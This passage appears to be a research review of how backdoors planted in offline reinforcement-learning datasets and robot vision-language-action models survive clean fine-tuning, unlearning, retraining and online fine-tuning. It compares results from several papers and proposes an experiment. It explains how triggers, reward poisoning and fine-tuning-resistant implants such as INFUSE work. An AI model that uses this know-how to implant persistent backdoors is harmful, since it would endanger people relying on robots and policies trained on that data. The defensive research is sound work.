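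Theoretical guarantees for this kind of learning are also hard to use. According to the 2025 paper on differential privacy, they usually rely on simplified problems and bound the distance from an optimal policy that nobody can obtain in practice. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that, in one simplified class of problems, poisoning is harder to resist offline than online.

Tests on corrupted data usually measure how much ordinary performance a method preserves. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes such a test on Half-Cheetah, using policies trained with medium noise. The attacker either replaced the rewards in some trajectories with random numbers between −1 and 1 or reversed their signs.

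| Attack | Trajectories poisoned | Average return | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.0 | not applicable |
| Random rewards | 10% | 79.7 | 48.8 |
| Random rewards | 20% | 75.9 | 23.2 |
| Reversed rewards | 10% | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| Reversed rewards | 20% | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The policies did much better than the guarantee required. But these attacks contain no trigger and lower the return in every episode, here by 8% to 30%. Gong and colleagues' backdoor attack lowered the clean return by only 3.4%. A method could restore that 3.4% and still leave the backdoor working.

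### Whether conservative algorithms resist backdoors

A conservative offline algorithm might limit the damage from poisoned data by itself. The table shows how much return Gong and colleagues' policies lost with each of the nine algorithms when the trigger lasted 20 steps.

| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-off | 0.4% | 33.8% | 47.7% | 94.0% | 44.0% |
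| CQL | 48.2% | 58.9% | 54.9% | 36.1% | 49.5% |
| IQL | 80.2% | 59.4% | 63.5% | 9.1% | 53.0% |
| BCQ | 57.8% | 52.1% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 56.5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 86.4% | 41.3% | 76.2% | 35.5% | 59.9% |
| BEAR | 62.2% | 78.9% | 50.2% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| TD3+BC | 85.5% | 53.4% | 76.5% | 32.3% | 61.9% |
| AWAC | 65.7% | 67.7% | 71.1% | 48.9% | 63.4% |
| PLAS-P | 82.8% | 40.0% | 74.1% | 64.2% | 65.3% |

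On average, CQL lost about ten percentage points less of its return than behaviour cloning, but it still lost half. Gong and colleagues describe behaviour cloning as more vulnerable, although four algorithms that also keep the policy close to the data have higher average losses.

Several entries don't match the returns published beside them. The largest discrepancy is for BEAR on Half-Cheetah, where the return fell from 4,100 to 1,773. That is a loss of 52.0% on the rescaled measure, not the listed 78.9%. Correcting it would lower BEAR's average to 54.3%, below behaviour cloning. CQL's returns on Hopper give a loss of 39.8%, not the listed 48.2%, which would lower its average to 47.4%. The other discrepancies are under three percentage points.

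Half-Cheetah allows the fairest comparison, because eight of the nine policies had similar clean returns there. On that task, behaviour cloning lost 41.3% and CQL lost 58.9%. CQL's better average comes mainly from Hopper and Walker2D, and the behaviour cloning policy on Walker2D was already poor without the trigger, earning 835 compared with CQL's 3,507.

Conservatism may even make the problem worse. CQL assigns low value estimates to actions the data doesn't support, which ordinarily discourages untested and possibly dangerous behaviour. But in a triggered state, the data mostly supports the harmful action, so CQL assigns the low estimate to the correct one.

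AWAC copies the harmful action more strongly because the false reward makes that action seem good. This could explain why AWAC lost 67.7% on Half-Cheetah, far more than behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards.

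## Whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor

Someone who receives a finished policy can train it further on data they trust, which is called clean fine-tuning. Many developers do this anyway to adapt a policy to their own machine. In published tests, it removed some backdoors almost completely and left others nearly intact.

### Why clean data doesn't correct the response to a trigger

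Training corrects a policy where its actions differ from the recorded ones. Clean data contains no triggered states, so a policy can respond badly to the trigger and still fit the data perfectly.

A simple linear policy shows what follows from this. Let its action be

a = w · s + u · z

where s is the ordinary state and z is a separate feature that equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoor is the weight u, which pushes the action in a harmful direction. If the recorded action is a*, the error is e = a − a*. Training to minimise e²/2 changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is e · s for w and e · z for u. On clean data z is always 0, so the gradient for u is also 0, however long the training lasts.

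The only other influence on u is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage large values. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies u by 1 − ηλ, so after n steps the share left is

(1 − ηλ)^n

With learning rate η = 0.0003 and weight decay λ = 0.0001, u keeps about 99.85% of its size after 50,000 steps. Halving it would take 23 million steps. The table shows the effect of stronger decay at the same learning rate.

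| Decay strength, λ | Share of u left after 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 99.85% |
| 0.01 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22% |

Strong weight decay looks useful here because fine-tuning on clean data keeps restoring the weights that normal behaviour needs but never restores u. Too much decay would still harm normal behaviour.

The result also depends on how the software applies the decay. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Some software adds the decay to the gradient before this division. The decay is then the only gradient u receives, and Adam scales it up to a step of about η. A weight of 1 would shrink almost to zero within several thousand steps, even with λ = 0.0001. A developer could easily test this, but none of the experiments below isolates the effect of weight decay.

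### Where deep networks differ

Parts of a deep network can behave like u. Many networks use units that output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. If a unit is active only when the trigger is present, clean data gives its weights no gradient. For this reason, a defence called fine-pruning deletes units that are rarely active on clean data before fine-tuning.

Most policies have no separate input for the trigger. Gong and colleagues' robot triggers are ordinary velocity readings set to particular values, so the weights that respond to them also process clean states. Fine-tuning can change these shared weights and, as a side effect, the response to the trigger.

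Suppose that a training step corrects an error e in a clean state s. To a first approximation, this changes the action in the triggered state s + δ by

−η · e · K

where K = Σ (∂a(s)/∂θ_i) · (∂a(s + δ)/∂θ_i), summed over all the network's weights θ_i. K is large if the same weights strongly affect the action in both states.

A successful backdoor leaves the policy working well in clean states, so e is small and fine-tuning usually makes only a small change. A high learning rate η makes the change larger but doesn't direct it toward the correct action. Some changes also shift the clean and triggered actions equally, so the difference between them remains.

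Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem in its value estimates. The update for a clean record uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), and neither the current state s nor the next state s′ contains the trigger. Clean data therefore provide no evidence against the harmful action's inflated value in triggered states.

Directly correcting a policy's response to the trigger requires training data that includes triggered states. A developer who has recovered the trigger can add these states, and a policy that gathers its own experience might encounter them.

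### The test on offline reinforcement learning

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned policies on the clean, original versions of the records they had altered. The policies had not been trained on these versions, which came from the same source as the rest of the file. There were 100,000 of them for Half-Cheetah.

Fine-tuning lasted for 50,000 "training epochs", 10% of the original 500,000. These epochs were probably single updates, because 500,000 passes over a million records would take an impractical amount of computing. The other training settings stayed the same.

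They then showed the trigger at every 20th step and recorded how much the policies' performance had changed on the rescaled measure described earlier. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, gives the improvement needed to cancel the trigger's effect, assuming fine-tuning left the clean return unchanged.

| Task | Loss from the trigger before fine-tuning | Change in triggered performance after fine-tuning | Change needed for full recovery |
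|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 39.2% | +3.4% | about +64% |
| Half-Cheetah | 23.4% | +8.1% | about +31% |
| Walker2D | 29.9% | −0.9% | about +43% |
| Carla-Lane | 17.2% | +1.2% | about +21% |

Fine-tuning recovered roughly a quarter of the lost performance on Half-Cheetah and about a twentieth on Hopper and Carla-Lane. On Walker2D, the policies did slightly worse after fine-tuning. Some of the improvement may have come from generally better control, since fine-tuning used records the policies had not been trained on.

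Gong and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence on offline-trained policies, but they tested only one way of fine-tuning, without varying the learning rate, the duration or the amount of clean data. They also measured the result with isolated triggered steps, which do less damage than a trigger lasting 20 steps in a row. The experiment shows that a short round of fine-tuning with ordinary settings is not a dependable defence, but it leaves open whether more fine-tuning would work.

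### An earlier test on imitation learning

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) had already tried clean fine-tuning on policies for two-player games. They trained the policies by imitation learning, and the trigger was an action by the opponent, such as standing still. In Run to Goal, two simulated robots start facing each other and race to their own finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, one robot tries to block the other, and in Sumo each tries to knock the other down.

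Researchers generated 1,000 normal episodes, fine-tuned the backdoored policies on them for 200 epochs, and then had the policies play 1,000 games per environment. The table shows how often the policies won. The last column, calculated from the others, compares the gain in win rate with the difference the trigger originally made.

| Game | No trigger, before fine-tuning | Trigger, before | Trigger, after | Share of loss recovered |
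|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | none |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

The paper's table shows that winning rates in three games rose by between 6.8 and 15.2 percentage points. The wording in the text, "improve from 6.8% to 15.2%", could be misread as a rise from one level to another.

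In two of the games, the fine-tuned policies recovered more than half of the loss. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, however, fine-tuning made the triggered policy worse, and Wang, Javed and colleagues suggest that the policy had overfitted the new episodes. They conclude that fine-tuning works only in an "extremely limited sense", which seems too pessimistic for the first two games.

A further 500 epochs changed the winning rates by no more than about one percentage point. This fits the argument above, because once a policy reproduces the clean episodes, little error remains to change its weights. The researchers offer a similar explanation, noting that the trigger action seldom occurs in normal play. But robots do sometimes pause in ordinary games, so the clean episodes may have contained movements similar to the trigger. That could explain why fine-tuning helped more here than in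 Gong and colleagues' experiments, although the tasks, networks and training methods also differ.

### What happens at higher learning rates

*When the World Lies* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both the learning rate and the amount of clean data. The backdoor was in a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. Developers can train a policy on these predictions instead of on the real system. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about backdoors in the policy itself.

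For each setting, the researchers fine-tuned the world model on clean data and trained a new policy with it. They did the same with a world model that had no backdoor. The table gives the policies' returns without and with the trigger.

| Clean data | Learning rate | World model with a backdoor | World model without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount | 0.0001 | 952, then 17 | 957, then 955 |
| Full amount | 0.001 | 811, then 65 | 863, then 846 |
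| Full amount | 0.003 | 648, then 670 | 156, then 121 |
| Smaller amount | 0.0001 | 964, then 49 | 957, then 954 |
| Smaller amount | 0.001 | 959, then 120 | 890, then 865 |
| Smaller amount | 0.003 | 52, then 59 | 51, then 43 |

At the lowest rate, fine-tuning preserved normal performance and barely affected the backdoor. At the highest rate, the trigger no longer reduced the return, but the fine-tuned policies performed much worse even without the trigger. With the smaller amount of data, they hardly worked.

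The best repair used the highest rate and the full amount of data, and kept about two thirds of the normal return. But the same setting reduced the clean world model's return by more than four fifths, so a developer couldn't rely on it.

The control is valuable because a damaged policy can look repaired. If the return is 52 without the trigger and 59 with it, the trigger doesn't lower the return only because the policy already performs poorly without it.

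A developer would also struggle to choose a learning rate that removes the backdoor. All these researchers knew the trigger, so they could see when it stopped working. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the clean return, which was highest at the lowest learning rate, where the backdoor was strongest.

### Robot models that users fine-tune as a matter of course

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Users normally download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on demonstrations of their own tasks, often by imitation learning. An attacker who distributes the pretrained model therefore has a reason to make its backdoor survive this fine-tuning.

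In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), Zhou, Wei and colleagues compared several attacks after clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. The attacks included their own, INFUSE, and an earlier one from *BadVLA* (2025).

They define attack success as

(1 − T_p / T_c) · (N_p / N_c)

up to a maximum of 100%. T is the rate at which the robot completes its task with the trigger present and N the rate without it, while p and c stand for the poisoned and clean models. An attack scores highly if the trigger makes the robot fail and the robot otherwise works normally. The table averages the results over four groups of tasks.

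| Model after clean fine-tuning | Tasks completed without trigger | Tasks completed with trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 96.4% | 95.4% | not applicable |
| BadVLA | 87.1% | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| INFUSE | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |

Fine-tuning left the INFUSE backdoor almost fully effective. It also failed to fully remove BadVLA, one of the earlier backdoors that Zhou, Wei and colleagues describe as "easily erased". When the trigger was present, the fine-tuned BadVLA model completed a third fewer tasks than the clean model. A robot that fails more than a third of its attempts whenever a certain object is in view isn't safe to use.

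The comparison may be unfair to BadVLA. Zhou, Wei and colleagues ran both BadVLA and their own attack, and they say BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. Their tests of their own attack are therefore more informative. They implanted the backdoor in the same network in three ways, and after fine-tuning the attack succeeded 10.8%, 42.2% and 95.3% of the time.

The true attack success rate for the weakest version is below 10.8%. On one group of tasks, that model succeeded 76.0% of the time without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger did no harm. The formula still gives an attack success rate of 15.3% because it compares the model with a clean one that succeeded more often. Fine-tuning had removed the backdoor here but left the robot less capable.

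How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on how the attacker implanted it. A developer who tests fine-tuning on their own backdoor can't assume fine-tuning will work equally well on someone else's.

The difference also appeared with two other models in simulation, where attack success was 45.2% and 39.4% for BadVLA, and 85.9% and 91.7% for INFUSE. On a real robot arm, it was 36.6% for BadVLA and 79.8% for INFUSE. The real-robot results are harder to interpret because even the clean model completed only 29% of its tasks.

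More fine-tuning may help only slightly. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a backdoor in another vision-language-action model on one LIBERO task group, with 500 clean and 500 triggered episodes per setting.

| Clean fine-tuning | Attack success | Tasks completed without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

Training for five times as long lowered attack success by another four percentage points and normal success by about the same amount. The backdoor makes the robot perform a different movement that also requires skill, so the researchers think part of the decline in attack success reflects a general loss of ability. These success rates aren't directly comparable with those for INFUSE, which measure something different.

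### Unlearning the poisoned records

Gong and colleagues suggest machine unlearning as another defence but don't test it. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of selected records from a trained model. Exact unlearning produces the same kind of model as retraining without those records. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to behave similarly, with less computation.

*TrajDeleter* (2024) introduced an approximate method for removing the influence of whole trajectories from a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning. It trains the policy to perform worse in states linked to those trajectories while maintaining its performance on the others. A companion method, TrajAuditor, checks whether the deleted trajectories still influence the policy.

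It is unclear how well this would work on a backdoor. A poisoned policy already performs badly in triggered states, but the false rewards inflate its estimated performance. Lowering that estimate might make the policy less likely to take the harmful action, but wouldn't teach it the correct one.

The developer also has to find the poison before unlearning it. If the poison is scattered across nearly every trajectory, a method that unlearns whole trajectories would have to unlearn nearly the whole dataset. Unlearning is more promising if the developer can trace the poison to a few trajectories or a single contributor.

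Deletion can also strengthen a backdoor, as Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *UBA-ORL*.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding the poisoned data. They implant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to overwrite the unknown one, and then make the model unlearn the harmless backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined this approach in language models that can take actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Fine-tuning on the harmless backdoor erased the original, weakened it, left it unchanged, or caused the original trigger to produce the new, harmless response. These four outcomes occurred at comparable rates.

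The researchers report that decontamination reliably stopped the malicious actions, although a model could still recognise the trigger afterward. Language-model agents differ greatly from robot controllers, so this result is a reason to try the method on offline-trained policies but doesn't show that it works on them.

### Retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch on trusted data discards the old weights, so a backdoor in them can't carry over. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the trigger barely affected policies trained only on clean data, whereas fine-tuning the poisoned policies removed little of the trigger's effect.

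The obstacle to training a replacement for a suspect policy is usually a shortage of trusted data. A developer with a million clean transitions has little reason to keep the suspect policy except to save computing time, but 10,000 may be too few to train a good policy from scratch. Fine-tuning is attractive when clean data is scarce because it keeps skills the small dataset doesn't teach, but it can preserve the backdoor for the same reason.

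Gong and colleagues don't report training a new policy on only the clean records they used for fine-tuning. That comparison would show how much performance a developer loses by starting again. For Half-Cheetah, 100,000 transitions might be enough to train a useful policy, even if the simulated cheetah ran somewhat slower than it would with a policy trained on the full file.

Few users of vision-language-action models could repeat the original training, which requires large amounts of data and compute. They can instead fine-tune a pretrained model from a source they trust more. Retraining only part of a suspect model is less safe, because the attacker may have put the backdoor in the part that isn't retrained.

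Retraining from scratch also requires trustworthy software. In experiments with online reinforcement learning on Atari games, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that a compromised component in the training software can implant the backdoor again each time a developer retrains. Before retraining, a developer should therefore replace the data and reinstall the training software from a verified source.

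## Whether a backdoor survives online fine-tuning

A developer can also keep training an offline-trained policy on the results of its own actions, in a simulator or on the real machine. This offline-to-online fine-tuning can expose the policy to the actual consequences of its harmful action, which clean records can't do. But that happens only if the trigger appears during fine-tuning, and many methods also keep training on the old dataset, which may be poisoned.

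No published experiment appears to measure whether a backdoor from a poisoned offline dataset survives online fine-tuning. The available evidence comes from arithmetic, studies of how policies forget skills, and retraining experiments on policies backdoored in other ways.

### What changes when training goes online

At each online step, the policy acts and the environment returns a true reward and a true next state. The algorithm usually stores this transition in a replay buffer, a growing collection of experience, and draws random batches from it to update the policy and its value estimates. The policy also explores, sometimes taking actions other than the one it currently ranks highest.

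If the trigger appears during fine-tuning, the harmful action earns its true reward and its estimated value should fall. The policy may then find a better action through exploration. But a brief appearance provides only weak evidence against the harmful action. A robot that sees the trigger for a single step will probably recover, so the harmful action will seem only slightly worse than the correct one.

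Online training also changes which states the policy visits. As a simulated cheetah learns to run faster, velocities that were common in the original recording may become rare, so a trigger made of those velocities may occur by chance less often.

### How often training encounters the trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs naturally once per million steps. In 250,000 online steps, the expected number of triggered transitions is

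250,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.25

and the chance of encountering none is e^(−0.25), or 78%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| How often the trigger occurs | Expected triggered transitions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 1,000 | 250 | almost 100% |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 1 step in 100,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 step in 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Only when an attacker presents it | 0 | 0% |

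These figures assume that triggered steps occur independently. If a trigger such as a roadside sign stays in view for 20 steps, the expected number of triggered steps is the same, but they come in groups of 20. At one triggered step per million, the chance of encountering any would fall from 22% to about 1%.

Longer online training makes an encounter with the trigger more likely, but researchers typically train for a modest number of steps. *Cal-QL* (2023), which introduced a version of CQL designed for later online training, used between 100,000 and 1.25 million online steps, depending on the task. If a trigger appears on average once in a million steps, even the longest of these runs would have a 29% chance of never encountering it. Training on real machines is often much shorter. In one experiment described below, a robot arm mastered its task after about 8,000 steps, so fewer than one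 such run in 100 would include the trigger.

Gong and colleagues' backdoors also respond to slightly noisy versions of the trigger, so natural near-matches during fine-tuning could activate a backdoor and help correct it. Nobody has measured how often these near-matches occur.

### When the old dataset stays in use

Many developers keep the offline dataset during online training because discarding it can ruin the policy. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated kitchen task. Without the offline data, the success rates of policies trained with CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% and didn't recover. Cal-QL recovered from an initial drop but hardly improved on its original performance.

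They trace the collapse to the value estimates. Conservative offline training gives low estimates to unfamiliar actions. Once the policy starts acting online, it tries some of these actions, and their low values spread to the estimates for other actions through the term γ · Q(s′, a′). By the time the estimates recover, the policy has forgotten what it learned offline.

Keeping the data prevents this collapse but also keeps teaching the backdoor. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, introduced RLPD, which takes half of every batch from the offline dataset and half from new experience. If a batch contains 256 records and 10% of the dataset is poisoned, the average number of poisoned records in each update is

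256 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 12.8

or about 13. The table compares this with other sampling rules, assuming a dataset of one million transitions.

| Method | Where each batch comes from | Poisoned records per batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| RLPD | Half from the offline dataset | about 13 |
| Cal-QL, mixing ratio 0.25 | A quarter from the offline dataset | about 6 |
| Cal-QL, merged buffers | Old and new records, sampled uniformly | about 26 at first, 20 after 250,000 steps |
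| WSRL | New experience only | 0 |

Cal-QL's mixing ratio is configurable, so a developer has to check its value in their own software. According to Zhou, Peng and colleagues, IQL normally starts with the offline dataset already in the replay buffer, which is the merged case.

The calculation for RLPD relies on random sampling. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises this sampling for ignoring how useful each transition is, and proposes choosing records more selectively. That could make matters worse on poisoned data, because a sampler that favours actions with apparently high returns might choose poisoned records more often due to their false rewards.

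With one update per online step, a run of 250,000 steps uses poisoned records about 3.2 million times. By comparison, suppose the trigger occurs naturally once, halfway through the run. RLPD draws 128 new-experience records per update from a buffer that grows from 125,000 to 250,000, so it will use this transition about

128 × ln(250,000 / 125,000) ≈ 89

times before training ends. Over the same period, it will use poisoned records 1.6 million times, or about 18,000 times as often. One true experience of the trigger would therefore have almost no effect on the value estimates.

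RLPD trains a new policy from scratch, so there is no earlier policy for a backdoor to survive in, but the new policy could still learn the backdoor. RLPD's half-and-half sampling also appears in methods that train offline first. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added an offline phase of one million updates to RLPD and kept the same sampling for the 300,000 online steps that followed. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, is also built on RLPD.

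Zhou, Peng and colleagues' own method, WSRL (Warm Start Reinforcement Learning), discards the old dataset. For the first 5,000 online steps, the pre-trained policy acts without being updated, which fills the replay buffer with experience fairly similar to the old data. An ordinary online algorithm, soft actor-critic, then continues the training. WSRL avoided the collapse and generally learned at least as fast as methods that kept the old data.

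In another test, a real robot arm had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The offline-trained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of online training with WSRL, it succeeded in all 20. A policy trained with SERL, which kept the offline data, still failed every attempt after 50 minutes of training.

WSRL therefore seems a better choice than RLPD if the developer distrusts the dataset, although nobody has tested it on poisoned data. It still starts from the old policy and value function, and either could carry the backdoor. In some tasks, starting from the old value function brought no extra benefit. In those tasks, a developer could train a new one, which would at least discard the false values attached to the harmful action.

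### Whether unvisited behaviour fades

If fine-tuning no longer uses the old data and the trigger never appears, a backdoor with its own weights should survive, according to the missing-gradient argument from the previous section. But policies often lose skills that aren't used during fine-tuning, so a backdoor might disappear in the same way.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this loss in three settings. In one, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall and push another object around a wall. The researchers started with a policy that could already do the last two tasks and fine-tuned it on the full sequence. It forgot them while learning the first two. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the last task had fallen to zero.

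The same problem occurred in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with many rooms. A policy trained to play from Room 7 onward had to learn the whole game from the beginning. It took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7 again, and by then its success rate there had fallen considerably. Further practice raised the rate, but not to its original level.

Both of those policies came from online reinforcement learning. The third, which plays the dungeon game NetHack, is closer to an offline-trained policy because its developers trained it by imitation on 115 billion recorded transitions. It scored over 5,000 points before fine-tuning, and ordinary online fine-tuning made it worse. Fine-tuning with techniques that prevent forgetting raised the score to over 10,000.

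A small example in the same paper shows why the loss occurs. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to return home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and the probability that it steps right is

σ(w · o + b)

where o is the observation and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The agent already knows how to walk home and has to learn to walk out. An update that makes it more likely to step right on the way out changes w by −αc and b by α, where α is a small positive number. This raises the input to σ by

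α(1 + c²) on the way out and α(1 − c²) on the way back.

If c is 0.1, the second change is 98% as large as the first, so learning to walk out makes the agent forget how to walk home. If c is 1, the second change is zero and the agent forgets nothing. In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, smaller values of c caused more forgetting.

Online fine-tuning no longer visits triggered states, so, as in clean fine-tuning, it can change the response to the trigger mainly through weights that ordinary states also use. Gong and colleagues' velocity triggers resemble normal states and probably share more weights with them than the white camera patch does. Backdoors with velocity triggers may therefore be more likely to fade, though nobody has tested this.

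The size of the updates also matters. Clean fine-tuning changes a policy little if it already fits the data. Online training can cause much larger changes because the policy encounters new states and the value estimates have to adjust. Zhou, Peng and colleagues found that WSRL's policy stayed almost the same in the states it visited online but changed in at least some states from the old dataset. This suggests that behaviour in unvisited states can change even when the task stays the same. However, the value function remained close to the original in both sets of states, so a false high value for the harmful action might persist.

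*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) gives a way to calculate which effect dominates. Let L_b be a loss that is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's chosen behaviour. If G is the gradient of ordinary training, G_b is the gradient of L_b, and η is the learning rate, one small update changes L_b by approximately

−η · (G · G_b)

If the two gradients share no weights, their product is zero and the backdoor is unchanged. Ordinary training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. The researchers used this approximation to study supervised fine-tuning of language-model agents, but it holds for any small gradient step. Only someone who knows the trigger can compute the product. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack's success more than any other training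 stage, but some attacks still worked after later reinforcement learning.

An attacker can also prepare for later training, as INFUSE did for robot models that users fine-tune on clean demonstrations.

The response to the trigger may change without becoming safe. A precise movement, such as inserting a peg, fails after almost any large change, but a harmful response can change a lot and remain harmful, because many different actions can make a running robot fall. Forgetting a backdoor is therefore less reliable than correcting it. Forgetting is most likely to help if the triggered state closely resembles ordinary ones, because the policy may then respond as it would without the trigger.

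Techniques that stop a policy from forgetting useful skills could also protect a backdoor. The most effective technique in the robot-arm and Montezuma's Revenge experiments repeatedly trained the policy to copy its original actions in states from its earlier training. If those states come from a poisoned dataset, this will also train the policy to repeat the harmful action.

An alternative called kickstarting copies the original policy's actions only in states that the current policy visits. In NetHack, it had difficulty preserving the ability to solve a puzzle level that the policy rarely reached early in training, while rehearsing recorded states preserved it. Kickstarting might therefore be safer when the dataset is suspect. It was the best technique overall in NetHack, but it failed completely in the other two settings, where the original policy had never learned the early part of the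 task.

### What happened when researchers retrained backdoored policies

Yu, Yin and colleagues retrained backdoored policies as a baseline for *BehaviorGuard*, their method for monitoring a policy as it runs. They used PPO, an online algorithm that learns only from recent experience. None of the original policies came from offline reinforcement learning. The attacks on the Atari games and the cooperative teams take place during online reinforcement learning, and the attack on the competitive games, BACKDOORL, uses imitation learning.

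The table shows average returns for the Atari games and winning percentages for the others. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how much of the performance lost to the trigger was recovered by retraining.

| Task | Before retraining: without trigger, with trigger | After retraining: without trigger, with trigger | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3, then 33.1 | 435.1, then 309.0 | 67% |
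| Space Invaders | 722.2, then 114.1 | 762.1, then 752.0 | all |
| Pong | 16.9, then 2.1 | 7.1, then 3.0 | 6% |
| You Shall Not Pass (competitive) | 48.7, then 18.3 | 37.3, then 27.7 | 31% |
| Sumo (competitive) | 33.0, then 15.9 | 27.2, then 27.8 | 70% |
| Run to Goal (competitive) | 49.9, then 18.8 | 48.9, then 37.4 | 60% |
| QMIX (cooperative) | 99.1, then 21.9 | 98.6, then 82.6 | 79% |
| COMA (cooperative) | 95.1, then 35.7 | 95.7, then 82.3 | 78% |

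QMIX and COMA are algorithms for training teams of agents. The paper says that retraining partly mitigates backdoors in single-agent and cooperative tasks but fails in all the competitive ones. Its results don't fully fit that division, because retraining recovered more of the loss in two competitive games, Sumo and Run to Goal, than in Pong, a single-agent game.

Some of the remaining loss isn't due to the backdoor. In Sumo, the retrained policy won about as often with the trigger as without it, so the trigger no longer had a measurable effect. The policy's winning rate stayed below the original 33.0% because retraining made it worse overall. In Pong, retraining more than halved the return without the trigger, and the trigger still reduced it further.

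These results show that online training can greatly weaken a backdoor, but they don't explain how. Yu, Yin and colleagues describe the retraining only as PPO in the same environment with the same training budget, so it is unclear whether the trigger appeared during retraining. The Atari trigger was a small patch in the corner of the screen, which ordinary play would be unlikely to produce. If the patch was absent, the recovery in Breakout and Space Invaders is evidence that a backdoor can fade even if its trigger never appears during retraining. Otherwise, the policies may have learned the correct response to the patch.

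In the competitive games, the trigger was a sequence of opponent actions. Similar movements may occur in normal play, which would give fine-tuning some chance to correct the policy's response, but apparently not enough to restore its full winning rate.

### Poison that causes harm only during online training

Online fine-tuning can expose a developer to another kind of attack. In *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, Yu, Kang and Zhang altered rewards in an offline dataset so that the policy performed normally after offline training but got worse when online training began. They trained policies offline with CQL, then online with soft actor-critic, and carried the offline dataset into the replay buffer.

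The attack raises the estimated values of many actions together. If all the estimates rise by the same amount, the same action still has the highest estimate, so the offline policy doesn't change. During online training, the estimates for frequently used actions fall back to their true values, but rarely used actions keep their inflated estimates. The policy then starts trying those actions and performs badly until it learns their true values.

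In Walker2D, with 2% of the rewards altered, the return fell from about 3,800 to 2,500 during online training, while policies trained on clean data stayed between about 3,200 and 4,000. In Hopper, the return fell from about 3,000 to 2,600. The policies then recovered.

This has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. The damage appears in ordinary episodes, where the developer can see it and further training corrects it. Yu, Kang and Zhang assume that a policy will recover from any poisoned offline data if online training continues for long enough. That assumption is reasonable for mistakes the policy keeps making in ordinary episodes, but not for behavior that depends on a trigger that never appears during training.

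An acceptance test after offline training would miss this attack, so a developer should limit the damage the policy can do in its first online steps. But a temporary fall in return is weak evidence of poisoning, because clean policies also often get worse at the start of online training. The altered rewards may be easier to detect. In Hopper, rewards range from about 0 to 6, and the attack could change the selected ones by an average of up to 4. Recomputing rewards from the recorded motion would probably expose many of these changes.

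### The experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure backdoor survival directly with existing simulators and datasets. They would train some policies offline on poisoned versions of the Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D data and matching policies on clean data, then fine-tune all of them online for the same number of steps. They would vary what happens to the old data and how often the trigger appears.

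| Old data during online training | Trigger never appears | Trigger in 1 step per 10,000 | Trigger in 1 step per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded, as in WSRL | Does the backdoor fade by itself? | Do a few true experiences correct it? | Do many true experiences correct it? |
| Half of each batch, still poisoned | Does replay preserve it? | Does replay outweigh a few corrections? | Does replay outweigh many corrections? |
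| Half of each batch, poison replaced with the original records | Does clean replay weaken it? | Does clean replay help correction? | Does clean replay help correction? |

With three tasks and five training runs for each combination, this would require 135 fine-tuning runs of backdoored policies and another 135 of clean ones. The researchers should record how many triggered transitions each run contains and measure clean and triggered returns throughout training, using the clean policies as the control for both returns.

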